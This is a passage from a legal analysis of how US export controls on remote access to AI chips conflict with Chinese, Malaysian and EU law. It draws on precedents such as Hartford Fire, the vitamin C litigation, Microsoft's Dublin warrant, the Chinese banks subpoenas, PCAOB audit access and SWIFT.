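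A general law can create a conflict without a specific order if its words plainly cover the act. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids unapproved disclosure to foreign enforcement bodies, and nobody has to issue an order first. It is less clear whether broader phrases, such as "discriminatory restrictive measures", cover a compute rule. An order that names the rule removes the doubt and makes punishment more likely. But as Hui and colleagues point out, Decree 835 provides only that the Ministry of Justice "may" announce that a foreign measure is improper, so a company can't infer from the lack of an order that China accepts the measure.

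A permit from either state can remove the conflict. A BIS license would let the provider keep its Chinese customer, and Chinese law has its own approvals and exemptions. Customer consent helps only where the law protects the customer, and it can't replace an approval that only the state can give. Sometimes the simplest solution is for the customer itself to send its ownership papers to BIS from outside the host state.

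A company that hasn't applied for permission has not yet shown that the laws conflict. But Decree 835 sets no deadline for answering an application, and the American grace period for existing services ends on February 17, 2027. A provider could therefore face a true conflict for some months even if it eventually gets permission.

### How US courts define a true conflict

Comity is the weight a court gives to another state's laws and interests when deciding whether to enforce its own. The leading US case on when comity matters is the Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. et al. v. California et al.* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs had accused insurance companies, including London reinsurers (firms that insure other insurers), of conspiring to force certain American insurers to change their insurance policies. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they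 had done. The Court held, by five votes to four, that there was no true conflict between British and US law, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that US law prohibited, and they could have obeyed both by not coordinating.

On this test, a Malaysian law that allows data centers to serve Chinese companies does not conflict with an American rule against it. Even a Malaysian policy of encouraging such business would probably not create a conflict. Malaysian law would have to require data centers to serve these companies or forbid them to refuse.

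Four justices would have weighed a longer list of factors, including where the conduct took place and how strong each state's interest was. That approach would help a provider abroad, but it has lost support. *Throwback Thursday*, an essay on the case by a former Supreme Court clerk who worked on it, recounts that the Court called case-by-case weighing "too complex to prove workable" in 2004. In 2018 the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize US law, dropped the weighing test from its volume on foreign relations.

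A federal appeals court in New York nevertheless used such a list in 2021, in a price-fixing suit that American buyers of vitamin C had brought against Chinese manufacturers. According to the opinion in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (FindLaw), the trial court had awarded the buyers about $148 million. The appeals court found that Chinese law required the manufacturers to coordinate prices, so they could not obey both countries' laws. It also considered that the defendants were Chinese and had acted in China, and that the United States would expect a Chinese court to respect an American legal requirement in the reverse situation. The court dismissed the case, although it thought the harm to American buyers had been foreseeable.

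One judge dissented, and both main objections in the dissent apply to cloud providers. The dissent argued that Chinese law required at most a minimum price of $3.35 a kilogram, while the manufacturers had agreed on higher prices. By the same reasoning, a law that stops a provider from sending customer names abroad would not excuse it from checking customers. The dissent also argued that the manufacturers could have resigned from the export subcommittee that set prices. The majority answered that the manufacturers, as leading producers, had to coordinate whether or not they were members.

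A cloud provider can usually leave a country or decline a shipment of chips. If courts treated leaving as a way to obey both laws, very few providers would face a true conflict. That standard seems too strict for a provider that already has machines and customers in the country, though it is fair to one that has not yet bought the chips.

The 2021 ruling binds only the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. *Throwback Thursday* argues that the ruling misreads *Hartford Fire* and that the better reading would excuse a company only if it met the stricter conditions for a compulsion defense.

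### When foreign compulsion is a defense

Under the doctrine of foreign sovereign compulsion, a US court may excuse a violation of American law, or reduce the penalty, because another state compelled it. *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion* lists three conditions: the American law must leave room for the defense, the company must face a severe and likely punishment abroad, and the company must have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

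The Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss company had failed to produce documents because producing them risked criminal prosecution in Switzerland. It had made diligent efforts to comply and not colluded with the Swiss authorities to block inspection, so the Court held that dismissing its case was too harsh. The trial judge could still assume that the missing documents would have hurt the company.

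Later courts examined both the risk of punishment under foreign law and the party's efforts to comply with the court's order. In *Linde v. Arab Bank* (2013), a bank said that secrecy laws prevented disclosure, but it had handed over records in other cases without being prosecuted. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), a Chinese company resisted disclosure for months before mentioning Chinese law, and then failed to ask its government for permission. Both lost the argument. A cloud operator that wants to use the defense should therefore raise the foreign law early, apply for any available permit and keep a record of any refusal. If it privately asked Beijing to issue a prohibition order, a court would probably find collusion and reject the defense.

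The hardest condition to meet under a compute rule is that American law must leave room for the defense. Congress wrote an exception for foreign workplace law into its employment-discrimination statute, and courts accept compulsion as a defense in antitrust cases. But the *Primer* notes that some US laws, such as the one against joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries, exist to counter foreign laws, and that a broad compulsion defense would defeat their purpose. Export controls fall somewhere between these two groups. They restrict chips for security reasons, not to counter a foreign statute, but the regulations address foreign law directly.

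Under 15 CFR 734.12, anyone who complies with the export regulations must still comply with applicable foreign law, and anyone who complies with a foreign law "is not relieved of the responsibility of complying with U.S. laws and regulations". *Effect on foreign laws and regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reproduces the section as it stood in May 2025. The November 2026 rule amends part 734, but BIS mentions no change to section 734.12 in the rule's summary.

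The provision leaves a company liable under both legal systems, without giving either priority. A court might still reduce the penalty if Beijing had forced the company to act, but the provision's second sentence makes it hard to argue that the export regulations contain an unwritten exception for foreign compulsion.

### How far courts trust a foreign government's account of its law

If an American judge has to decide whether Chinese law forbids a report to BIS, the Chinese government may offer to explain its law. It did so in the vitamin C case, where the Ministry of Commerce told the court in a brief that the manufacturers had no choice.

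In 2016 the appeals court treated the ministry's reading as binding because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018). Eichensehr (2019) explains in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* that a federal court owes a foreign government's statement about its own law respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) told judges to consider how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is, why the government made it, how transparent its legal system is, what authority the official who made it has, and whether the government has said the same thing before.

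The last of these was awkward for China, which had told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it had given up export administration of vitamin C. When the case returned, the appeals court was somewhat suspicious of the ministry's account but still found it persuasive on the main point, partly because the ministry was the highest authority on Chinese exports. The dissenting judge thought the statement was self-serving and gave it no deference.

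In a compute dispute, a letter that a ministry writes after the lawsuit begins would be weaker evidence than an earlier official notice. The 2026 notices from China's Ministry of Justice against the EU's demands for information from Chinese companies could therefore help an operator. They show that China objected to broad requests by foreign regulators before anyone asked an American court about a list of cloud customers.

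### Why comity helps less against a licensing agency

Comity is most useful in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. The main case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), which followed the crash of a French-built plane in Iowa. The French manufacturers argued that a French law barred them from handing over documents except through a treaty procedure. The Supreme Court held that the treaty procedure was optional and that a foreign ban does not deprive an American court of the power to order production. But it told judges to consider the other state's interests, and listed five factors:

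- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether the party can get it in another way;
- which state's important interests would suffer more, from disclosure or from its absence.

If a US court demands every log from a European data center, the provider can use this list to support a narrower offer, such as one customer's records for one month, or to suggest a treaty request. The judge can narrow the order. If the provider still can't comply, the judge can choose a mild sanction or none.

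A company applying for an export license has no comparable order for a court to narrow. It may not ship the chips or start the service until BIS agrees, and comity does not entitle it to a license. If BIS refuses, the company goes without the chips, and there is no penalty for a judge to reduce. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of BIS's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can probably still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, but an argument that BIS should have given more weight to Malaysian interests would have little chance.

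BIS can take foreign law into account if it wants to. For example, it could accept a certificate in place of a customer list, or let an independent auditor see the names. The provider has to negotiate such terms, and its best opportunity is before it receives the license.

Even in disputes over records, national security weakens the case for comity. ALI's *DC Circuit Court Cites Foreign Relations 4th* reports that a federal appeals court upheld sanctions against Chinese banks that had resisted US subpoenas, even though the banks had tried in good faith to get Beijing's permission. The court stressed the harm to a national security investigation. The US government would very likely make the same argument about AI chips.

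### The four acts under three kinds of host law

A silent host has ordinary contract and licensing law but no law aimed at foreign compute rules. A host that is restrictive on data limits which records may leave the country or be given to a foreign authority. A blocking host forbids companies from carrying out specified foreign measures. A state can both restrict data and block foreign measures, as China does. The table shows the likely result where the home state's duty binds the company.

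| Act | Silent host | Host restrictive on data | Blocking host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the customer | No conflict | Usually none, if the provider asks only for what it needs and keeps the file in the host state | Possible, if the ban covers checks that help carry out the foreign rule |
| Refuse or stop service | No conflict, though the provider may owe damages | No conflict, because a limit on data does not require service | True conflict if the ban covers this refusal and the provider can get no permit or exemption |
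| Record and report | No conflict | Keeping records is usually lawful; sending them is a true conflict if the host refuses approval and no other route exists | True conflict if the ban covers the report, even where data law would allow the transfer |
| Admit inspectors | None for private auditors; foreign officials need the host state's consent | Private auditors may be able to visit but not to take copies away | True conflict if the ban covers helping the inspection |

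Checking a customer is the easiest act to reconcile with host law, since most states want companies to know whom they serve. Refusing a customer is easy to reconcile with a data law but difficult to reconcile with a blocking law. A home state that can't get reports out of a country because of that country's data law may therefore still be able to have providers refuse customers there.

### Site A: a cooperative host and an objecting customer state

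Once the Chinese customer at Site A asks to go from 600 to 800 H100s, the November rule requires the US provider to refuse the extra chips until it has a license.

For now, Malaysian law does not appear to prevent the provider from refusing the extra capacity. Two days after the US announcement, Malaysia's government said that data centers must comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore took a similar position. Its government does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and it is discussing the details of the rule with US authorities, as Ang reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Neither statement changes the law, and both governments have a commercial reason to want flexible rules. Malaysia, for example, has attracted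 nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021.

China objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. This is close to the language of the Blocking Rules, so the ministry may be preparing to issue an order, but these press statements are not legally binding.

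Even without an order, the customer may have a claim under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Hui and colleagues report that in May 2026 a Chinese technology company used that law to seek about $1.1 billion from Netherlands-based entities, which it accused of carrying out Dutch government measures. The provider at Site A could face a similar suit, and if a Chinese court held that the law covers a refusal in Malaysia, American and Chinese law would conflict on this point. The provider could still avoid the conflict by getting a BIS license. An American court would have little reason to excuse the provider for ignoring the US rule, because it is an American company and the refusal takes place outside China.

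Several facts would change the answer. If the customer stays at 600 chips, or runs only a recommender system, the provider has no duty to refuse. A Chinese order naming the US rule would create legal risk for any Chinese subsidiary that had signed the contract or helped to end it. The order would matter much less if the provider had no staff, sales or assets in China. A Malaysian law against complying with the US rule would create a true conflict with the host state, but Malaysia would risk its supply of chips by passing it.

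### Site B: little conflict until the advanced chips arrive

The licensed operator at Site B may have no duty under American rules as long as it offers only old accelerators, as Azure in China mostly does.

Suppose the operator wants to buy H200s under the January rule, but Beijing refuses to let it send the American exporter the required list of remote users. There is no true conflict yet, because no American law makes the operator buy the chips. It goes without them and keeps its existing business.

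The situation is different once the chips are running. The operator might discover that one tenant is a front for a company on the Entity List. The terms of the sale require the operator to stop that company from using the chips, but the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid it from refusing a Chinese customer because of an American list. If the tenant lied about its identity, the operator can probably end the contract for that lie and obey both laws. If the tenant told the truth, the operator may not have that option, and the two laws probably conflict.

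An official Chinese notice against the US rule would make the conflict much clearer. It would also allow the operator to ask the Ministry of Justice for permission to comply with the US rule. If the ministry agreed, the conflict would end. If it refused, the operator would have good evidence for a compulsion defense in an American court, though BIS could still stop the next shipment.

### Site C: a demand for records from the European Union

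At Site C, the legal form of the US government's request determines whether the US provider must produce its customer's records. A letter asking for voluntary help does not oblige the provider to do so, but a valid warrant or subpoena can compel it to produce records it controls, even if it stores them abroad.

European law limits foreign access to data but allows it in some cases, so the provider should sort the records by sensitivity before claiming a conflict. A company's name and the number of chips it rents reveal little about any individual. Logs that show what particular employees did are more sensitive, and the customer's stored files are more sensitive still. The provider might lawfully send the company's name and chip count, send the logs with names removed, and ask the US authorities to use a treaty request for the files.

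The two laws are probably not in true conflict if one of these routes would satisfy the request. A true conflict would arise if an American court ordered the full logs by a fixed date, a European regulator or court prohibited that transfer, and the treaty route was closed or too slow. The provider could then ask the American judge to apply the *Aérospatiale* factors and narrow the order. Its position would be weaker if BIS had made the same records a condition of a license for new chips, because the provider would have to persuade the agency to change its terms or do without the chips.

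## Learn from past orders to hand over records or admit inspectors

American authorities have long demanded that email providers, banks and auditors hand over records held abroad. In the four disputes below, the company or a foreign government objected. Two began with a demand for one set of records. The other two began with a demand for continuing access, which is closer to what a compute rule requires.

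### Microsoft and the email account in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's email account, which investigators linked to drug trafficking. According to the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the warrant covered the contents of every email, as well as address books, log-in times, network addresses, payment details and the customer's contacts with support staff.

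Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. The emails were in Dublin, in a data center run by a wholly owned subsidiary. Microsoft's system had sent them there based on the country code the customer gave at sign-up, and nobody had checked where the customer lived. Staff at some of Microsoft's American offices could have copied the emails remotely, but Microsoft refused and asked the court to quash the part of the warrant that covered them.

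The parties mainly disagreed about the reach of the Stored Communications Act rather than foreign law, although Ireland and a member of the European Parliament filed briefs. Two judges held that a warrant under the act works like a subpoena, so a company must produce any data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Microsoft and the government then agreed to a contempt finding so that Microsoft could appeal. In July 2016 the appeals court reversed because Congress had given no sign that these warrants applied overseas. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Irish or European law forbade the disclosure.

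The U.S. Supreme Court took the case, but Congress changed the law before the Court could rule. The CLOUD Act of March 23, 2018 requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether it is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant for the same information, and on April 17 the Court held in *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* that the original dispute, by then four years and four months old, was moot.

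Since the act, a provider can no longer refuse simply because the server is abroad. It can still object that disclosure would break foreign law, but the special procedure for doing so is narrow. Section 2703 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets these conditions:

- the demand is for the contents of communications;
- the provider reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States;
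- disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government";
- the provider files its motion within 14 days, unless it gets an extension.

A government qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement in force with the United States and its own laws give providers similar opportunities to object. The first two agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. If a provider meets the conditions, the judge weighs both governments' interests, the likely penalties, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the information another way in time. Until the judge rules, the provider must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to produce it.

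A provider whose data center is in a country without an agreement can't use this procedure. The provider could still ask for comity, because the section preserves other grounds for objecting, but the section gives the judge no instructions for weighing that request.

For compute reporting, the limit to "contents" matters more. A compute rule requires the customer's identity and some measure of what the customer rents, but seldom the customer's files. Under the same section, an agency with a suitable administrative subpoena can get a customer's name, address, session times, types of service and means of payment without notifying the customer. The number of chips isn't on that list, so the agency might need a court order for it. In either case the special motion is unavailable. Microsoft's conduct fits this division, since it handed over the account records in 2013 and fought only over the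 emails.

The CLOUD Act reaches far fewer records at a site with a licensed local operator. If 21Vianet holds the customer list and Microsoft can't obtain it, the list probably isn't in Microsoft's possession, custody or control.

### Three Chinese banks and a North Korea inquiry

In December 2017 the US government subpoenaed three banks headquartered in China for records from 2012 to 2017 on accounts linked to a defunct Chinese company. The records included statements, signature cards and papers on deposits and transfers. Investigators believed the company was a front for a sanctioned North Korean entity and had helped it export hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of coal and other minerals. The D.C. Circuit's *In re Sealed Case* (2019) notes that the government didn't suspect the banks of wrongdoing. The court withheld their names, but Bloomberg Law's *Contempt Against Chinese Banks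 in N.K. Sanctions Case Is Upheld* (2019) reported that they appeared to be China Merchants Bank, Bank of Communications and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank.

Two of the banks had American branches and had accepted the jurisdiction of US courts to open them. The third had only a correspondent account, which a foreign bank holds at an American bank to make dollar payments for its customers. The appeals court held that this account was enough to give US courts jurisdiction over the third bank.

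Chinese law prohibited the banks from giving the records directly to American investigators. The United States was supposed to request them from China's Ministry of Justice under a legal assistance agreement the two countries signed in 2000. The ministry wrote to the American judge, promising to handle such a request promptly and warning that the banks would face penalties if they bypassed the ministry. The banks asked for permission to produce the records, didn't get it, and withheld them.

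The US government refused to make the request because it expected the request to produce nothing. Over the previous decade, it had asked China for bank records 50 times. It had received no responsive records for 35 of those requests and considered most of the other 15 responses inadequate or late. But China had satisfied American prosecutors in some cases, and the US government could point to no earlier case in which the ministry had broken such a promise.

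In March 2019 the trial judge, Beryl Howell, ordered the banks to comply. When they didn't, she held them in contempt on April 10 and fined each $50,000 a day. The fines were suspended during an expedited appeal. The appeals court upheld her decision on July 30, about 19 months after the subpoenas.

The government accepted that producing the records would break at least some Chinese laws. That made this a true conflict, so Howell weighed the comity factors. The records came from outside the United States and the banks had acted in good faith, which favored the banks. The importance of the records and the precision of the request favored the government. She gave the most weight to national interests, and decided that the U.S. interest in stopping North Korea's weapons program outweighed China's interest in bank secrecy.

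The banks' best precedent was a 1987 ruling in which the same appeals court had refused to make a state-owned bank break another country's secrecy law. Some facts in 2019 favored the banks even more. For example, the earlier bank could have closed its branch in the country with the secrecy law, while a Chinese bank can't leave China. The appeals court still distinguished the 1987 case because it involved an ordinary domestic investigation and the bank's manager had been available to testify. It called the decision to enforce the subpoenas "a hard call" and deferred to the trial judge.

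Howell's view of the risk in China may be out of date. She found no case of a state-owned Chinese company suffering severely for obeying a foreign court, and thought Beijing was unlikely to punish banks in which it owned large stakes. China has since adopted its Data Security Law, which carries a maximum fine of about $740,000. A bank paying $50,000 a day to an American court would exceed that amount in 15 days, but violating the Chinese law could also lose the bank its Chinese business license. A judge today might therefore find more hardship, though probably not enough to outweigh a national security claim.

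The fine was modest for companies of this size, at about $18 million a year each. Howell warned in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In re Grand Jury Investigation* that she might increase it. She also refused to suspend it while a bank pursued every possible appeal. Contempt of this kind ends when the grand jury's term does, so a suspension might have let the bank outlast the investigation without paying anything.

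The US government could threaten something stronger, to have the banks' correspondent accounts closed. Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* reported in August 2019 that the Justice Department had not tried to do this. The two rulings establish that the banks had to produce the records, but not whether they did.

Congress then made such objections harder to sustain. Under a law that took effect in January 2021, prosecutors can subpoena records of any account at a foreign bank that has an American correspondent account. The records must still relate to one of several broad kinds of investigation, but Cohen, Massey and colleagues think this requirement places little or no restriction on prosecutors. Clifford Chance's *Enhanced U.S. Subpoena Authority* (2021) notes that a court may not cancel such a subpoena on the "sole basis" that foreign secrecy law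 forbids compliance. Congress could apply the same rule to cloud records, which would remove much of the protection that comity still offers a provider.

### Audit papers and inspectors in China

Companies that sell shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a watchdog set up under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. For many Chinese companies, that auditor is a Chinese firm in one of the four large international networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

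The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, demanded these firms' audit papers for particular investigations. The papers contain the evidence and notes behind an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, wanted to inspect the firms regularly, as it does elsewhere.

The firms refused to give the SEC the papers, saying that doing so would violate Chinese law. The SEC began proceedings against them in December 2012. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Settles Dispute with Chinese Accounting Firms*, an SEC judge ruled in January 2014 that the firms had violated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and barred them from practicing before the SEC for six months. The firms appealed to the commissioners and settled in February 2015.

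By then the firms had started to provide documents. The SEC censured them, and each agreed to pay $500,000 and follow set procedures for similar requests over the next four years. SEC Actions, a blog on the agency's cases, reports that the SEC suspended its proceedings on condition that the firms follow those procedures. The SEC now had a way to get documents for its investigations, but the PCAOB still could not inspect freely.

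Congress took a different approach in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. A PCAOB notice in the Federal Register explains that, under the act, the board determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. Companies that use those firms must then make disclosures in their annual reports. If the obstruction continued for three consecutive years, later shortened by Congress to two, the SEC had to ban trading in their shares.

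In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) determined that Chinese authorities were preventing complete inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and the PCAOB sent inspectors that autumn. According to TMTPost, it chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong without consulting the Chinese government. The inspectors saw complete audit papers, kept the information they needed and questioned the staff involved. On December 15, 2022, nearly two years after the act became law, the PCAOB withdrew its determination. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) complained that full compliance had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress.

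Penalties on the auditors could not achieve this because the auditors had no power to admit the inspectors. A Shanghai firm that paid $500,000 still had to obey the Chinese authorities. The delisting law instead threatened Chinese companies that raised money in New York, and Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* put the number at risk in the hundreds. Beijing presumably cared about those companies, and it could remove the threat by changing its position.

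The threat was also hard to negotiate away. The 2014 bar would have hurt Chinese companies too, by forcing them to replace their auditors, but the SEC was free to settle and did. The 2020 law required the SEC to ban trading if the board's findings continued for long enough, so Beijing knew the deadline and the consequence of missing it.

The PCAOB (2022) credits the law for its access. The board has an interest in praising a law that strengthened it, and Beijing may have had other reasons to want foreign investment in 2022. Still, the timing supports the board's explanation. Years of negotiation and fines had not opened the firms to full inspection, and the approaching ban was the main change.

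Access has continued, though the PCAOB reassesses it. The board published its first inspection reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms in May 2023. Penalties on auditors became more useful once the board could inspect their work. In November 2023, it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. This was nearly four times what the four firms had paid in 2015.

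The agreement still needs political attention. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, observed inspections in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a vice finance minister. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington was scrutinizing the agreement more closely at the time. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access.

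### SWIFT and the US Treasury

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing messages from its American branch and searching them for terrorist financing. The messages included names and account details, mostly of people not suspected of anything. SWIFT kept copies of each message at centers in both the Netherlands and Virginia, so the Treasury could get European payment data without sending anyone to Europe.

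SWIFT complied in secret until newspapers disclosed the program in June 2006. That September, the Belgian Privacy Commission found in its *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) that SWIFT was caught between American and European law but had made errors of judgment. According to passages quoted in EDRi's *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws*, SWIFT should have notified the authorities, informed the people concerned and followed the rules on sending personal data outside the EU.

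The Belgian government did not enforce these findings. Prime Minister Guy Verhofstadt said it would take no legal action to stop the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. In November, Swift (2006) sent the commission a reply of more than 60 pages arguing that the subpoenas were mandatory and that it had acted lawfully.

SWIFT then changed its legal and technical arrangements. It joined Safe Harbour, a program that let American organizations receive European personal data if they accepted certain privacy principles, according to *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. The EU's highest court struck down that program in 2015. In June 2007, the United States and the EU reached an understanding on how the Treasury would use SWIFT's data. That October, SWIFT announced a new center in Switzerland, which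 would let it process European messages within Europe, according to a timeline by the blog Surveillant Identity (2014).

In December 2008 the Belgian commission reached a much more favorable conclusion. Swift (2008) reported that the commission had found the company compliant with Belgian data law and obliged to obey lawful American subpoenas. Van Overstraeten and Cumbley (2009), in *SWIFT receives clean bill of health*, add that the commission required no further action and recognized the difficult position of companies facing such demands. The later investigation was longer and more detailed, and the changes SWIFT had made in the meantime may also have contributed to the new conclusion.

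At the end of 2009, SWIFT stopped copying European messages to Virginia. A Treasury subpoena served there no longer reached them, so the Treasury needed Europe's agreement to get them. The European Parliament rejected an interim deal in February 2010 but approved a revised one that took effect that August.

Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, explains why the Treasury needs it and is as narrow as possible. If Europol approves, the request becomes legally binding in the EU as well as in the United States, so SWIFT no longer has to choose between the two laws. Independent overseers, including one chosen by the European Commission, can question and block searches. The agreement came about four years after the program was disclosed and nearly nine years after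 it began.

### Current EU limits on reports from data centers

The EU has since written rules for this kind of demand in Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A foreign court judgment or administrative decision that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data can be recognized or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Other lawful grounds for transfer remain available.

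The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, published guidelines on the article in June 2025. According to the summary in Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, a company answering a foreign request needs both a legal basis for using the data and a ground for sending it abroad, and the request itself provides neither. An agreement can provide both, as can another part of the GDPR in some cases.

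The other grounds suit an occasional disclosure better than a monthly report. The GDPR allows a transfer necessary for a legal claim, but its preamble limits this to occasional transfers. Another exception, for a company's compelling legitimate interests, applies only if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people. A provider that had to send BIS the names of account holders every month would struggle to use either. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

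Much of the information a compute rule requires, such as a company's name and the number of chips it rents, is not personal data. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data held in the EU. Its main duty, reproduced in Prighter's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, is for cloud providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law.

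Article 32 therefore applies only when the access would conflict with another law, such as one on trade secrets or national security, so it is not a general ban on reporting. It clearly protects data that customers store in the cloud, but it is unclear how far it covers the provider's own business records, such as a count of rented chips created for billing.

Where Article 32 does apply, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, a provider that would otherwise risk breaking EU or national law may comply only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

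- it requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for instance by linking the data to particular suspects or violations;
- a court there can review the provider's objection;
- that court can take account of interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider must then disclose as little as the request allows. A subpoena about one suspected customer could meet these conditions, but a standing duty to report every large customer probably could not, because it isn't tied to a suspect. The limits on court review of BIS's licensing decisions would also make the other two conditions hard to meet.

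Germany's network regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *International governmental access to data*, offers to help companies seek the national authority's opinion needed for this assessment. It also states that Article 32 does not restrict exchanges of data between companies. A European operator could therefore give its chip supplier a list of corporate customers without breaching these rules, and the supplier could pass it to BIS. European regulators might object if the supplier's only role were to pass the list on, and sharing it could still breach a confidentiality clause or, if it named individuals, the GDPR.

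At Site C, regular reports with engineers' names or detailed logs would therefore be much harder to justify than a single company-level disclosure, unless the EU and the United States made an agreement.

### Which features carry over to compute reporting

| Dispute | Kind of demand | What ended it | Time taken | Closest compute demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | One account | Act of Congress and a new warrant | Four years and four months | A tenant's stored files at Site C |
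| Chinese banks | One set of past records | Appeals court ruling on the duty to produce | About 19 months | A subpoena for one customer's past usage |
| Auditors' papers | Repeated requests in investigations | Settlement with agreed procedures | About two years and two months | Requests for an operator's customer files |
| Audit inspections | Regular access | Delisting law, then an agreement | More than 15 years, including two under the law | Visits to a data center in China |
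| SWIFT | Continuing supply of data | EU–US agreement | About four years after disclosure | Regular reports from European data centers |

The two demands for regular access, by the PCAOB and the Treasury, both ended in agreements between public authorities, which seems more than a coincidence. A judge can decide whether one bank should produce five years of records on one company, but has much less to weigh when an agency asks for every large customer's details every month. The comity factors favor specific requests for records that matter to a particular case. A routine report covers mostly innocent customers, and the agency may not know in advance which entries it will need.

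Each new report may also be a new violation of host law. In the bank case, Beijing could have treated one disclosure under a court order as an exception, but it could hardly ignore a company that made monthly disclosures under a published rule. SWIFT supplied data for almost five years without a public conflict because the program was secret, but a license condition that many exporters and operators must know about can't stay secret for long.

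Legal assistance treaties don't fill this gap. The US–China agreement covers only criminal proceedings, so a BIS officer reviewing a license application can't use it to get an operator's tenant list. Even in criminal cases, the US experience with 50 requests suggests that China would often answer late or not at all.

The delays matter more for computing than for banking. Bank statements from 2012 were still useful evidence in 2019. The illustrative training run on 30,000 chips takes under six weeks, so a provider that produced its logs after 19 months could help BIS punish a violation but not stop the run. A licensing agency can avoid some of this delay by asking for records before it allows the chips to ship, because a late response then holds up the applicant's own shipment.

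Export controls also most resemble the delisting law at that point. In both cases the United States controls something the other side wants and can withhold it without entering foreign territory. BIS's threats against countries that tolerate evasion put pressure on the host government as well as the operator. But BIS can choose whether to carry out its threats, whereas the delisting law's trading ban followed once the PCAOB had made its findings.

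Access to chips may also give the United States less leverage than access to stock listings. A listed company needs the exchange every trading day, while an operator keeps its chips after delivery. China can also try to replace American accelerators with its own. And Beijing may consider a list of the companies renting the most AI computing more sensitive than most audit papers. The audit agreement shows that China can admit American inspectors when the consequences of refusing are serious enough, but a similar agreement for data centers would probably require a larger or more lasting incentive.

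Where a company keeps its records can determine which government is able to demand them. SWIFT put European messages beyond the reach of an American subpoena when it stopped keeping copies of them in Virginia. After Apple moved iCloud data and keys to Guizhou, Chinese authorities could seek them without going through the American legal system. A cloud provider can likewise report customers' ownership papers more easily if it collects them outside the host state.

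## Learn from past orders to cut off customers

SWIFT could pass on payment data in secret, but a customer notices within minutes when a provider cuts it off, and it usually has a contract to sue on. It can also seek to have its account restored, whereas the disclosure of a file can't be undone.

In the disputes below, customers lost phone lines, email, office software or a payment because of one state's sanctions, and another state or its courts had grounds to object. None of the disputes concerned AI chips, but cloud providers will soon face similar decisions because the November 2026 rule requires data centers to license or end certain existing services by February 17, 2027.

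### Bank Melli and the EU blocking statute

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions that restricted trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya, even by non-American companies. Article 5 forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption if disobeying the foreign law would seriously harm its own interests or the EU's.

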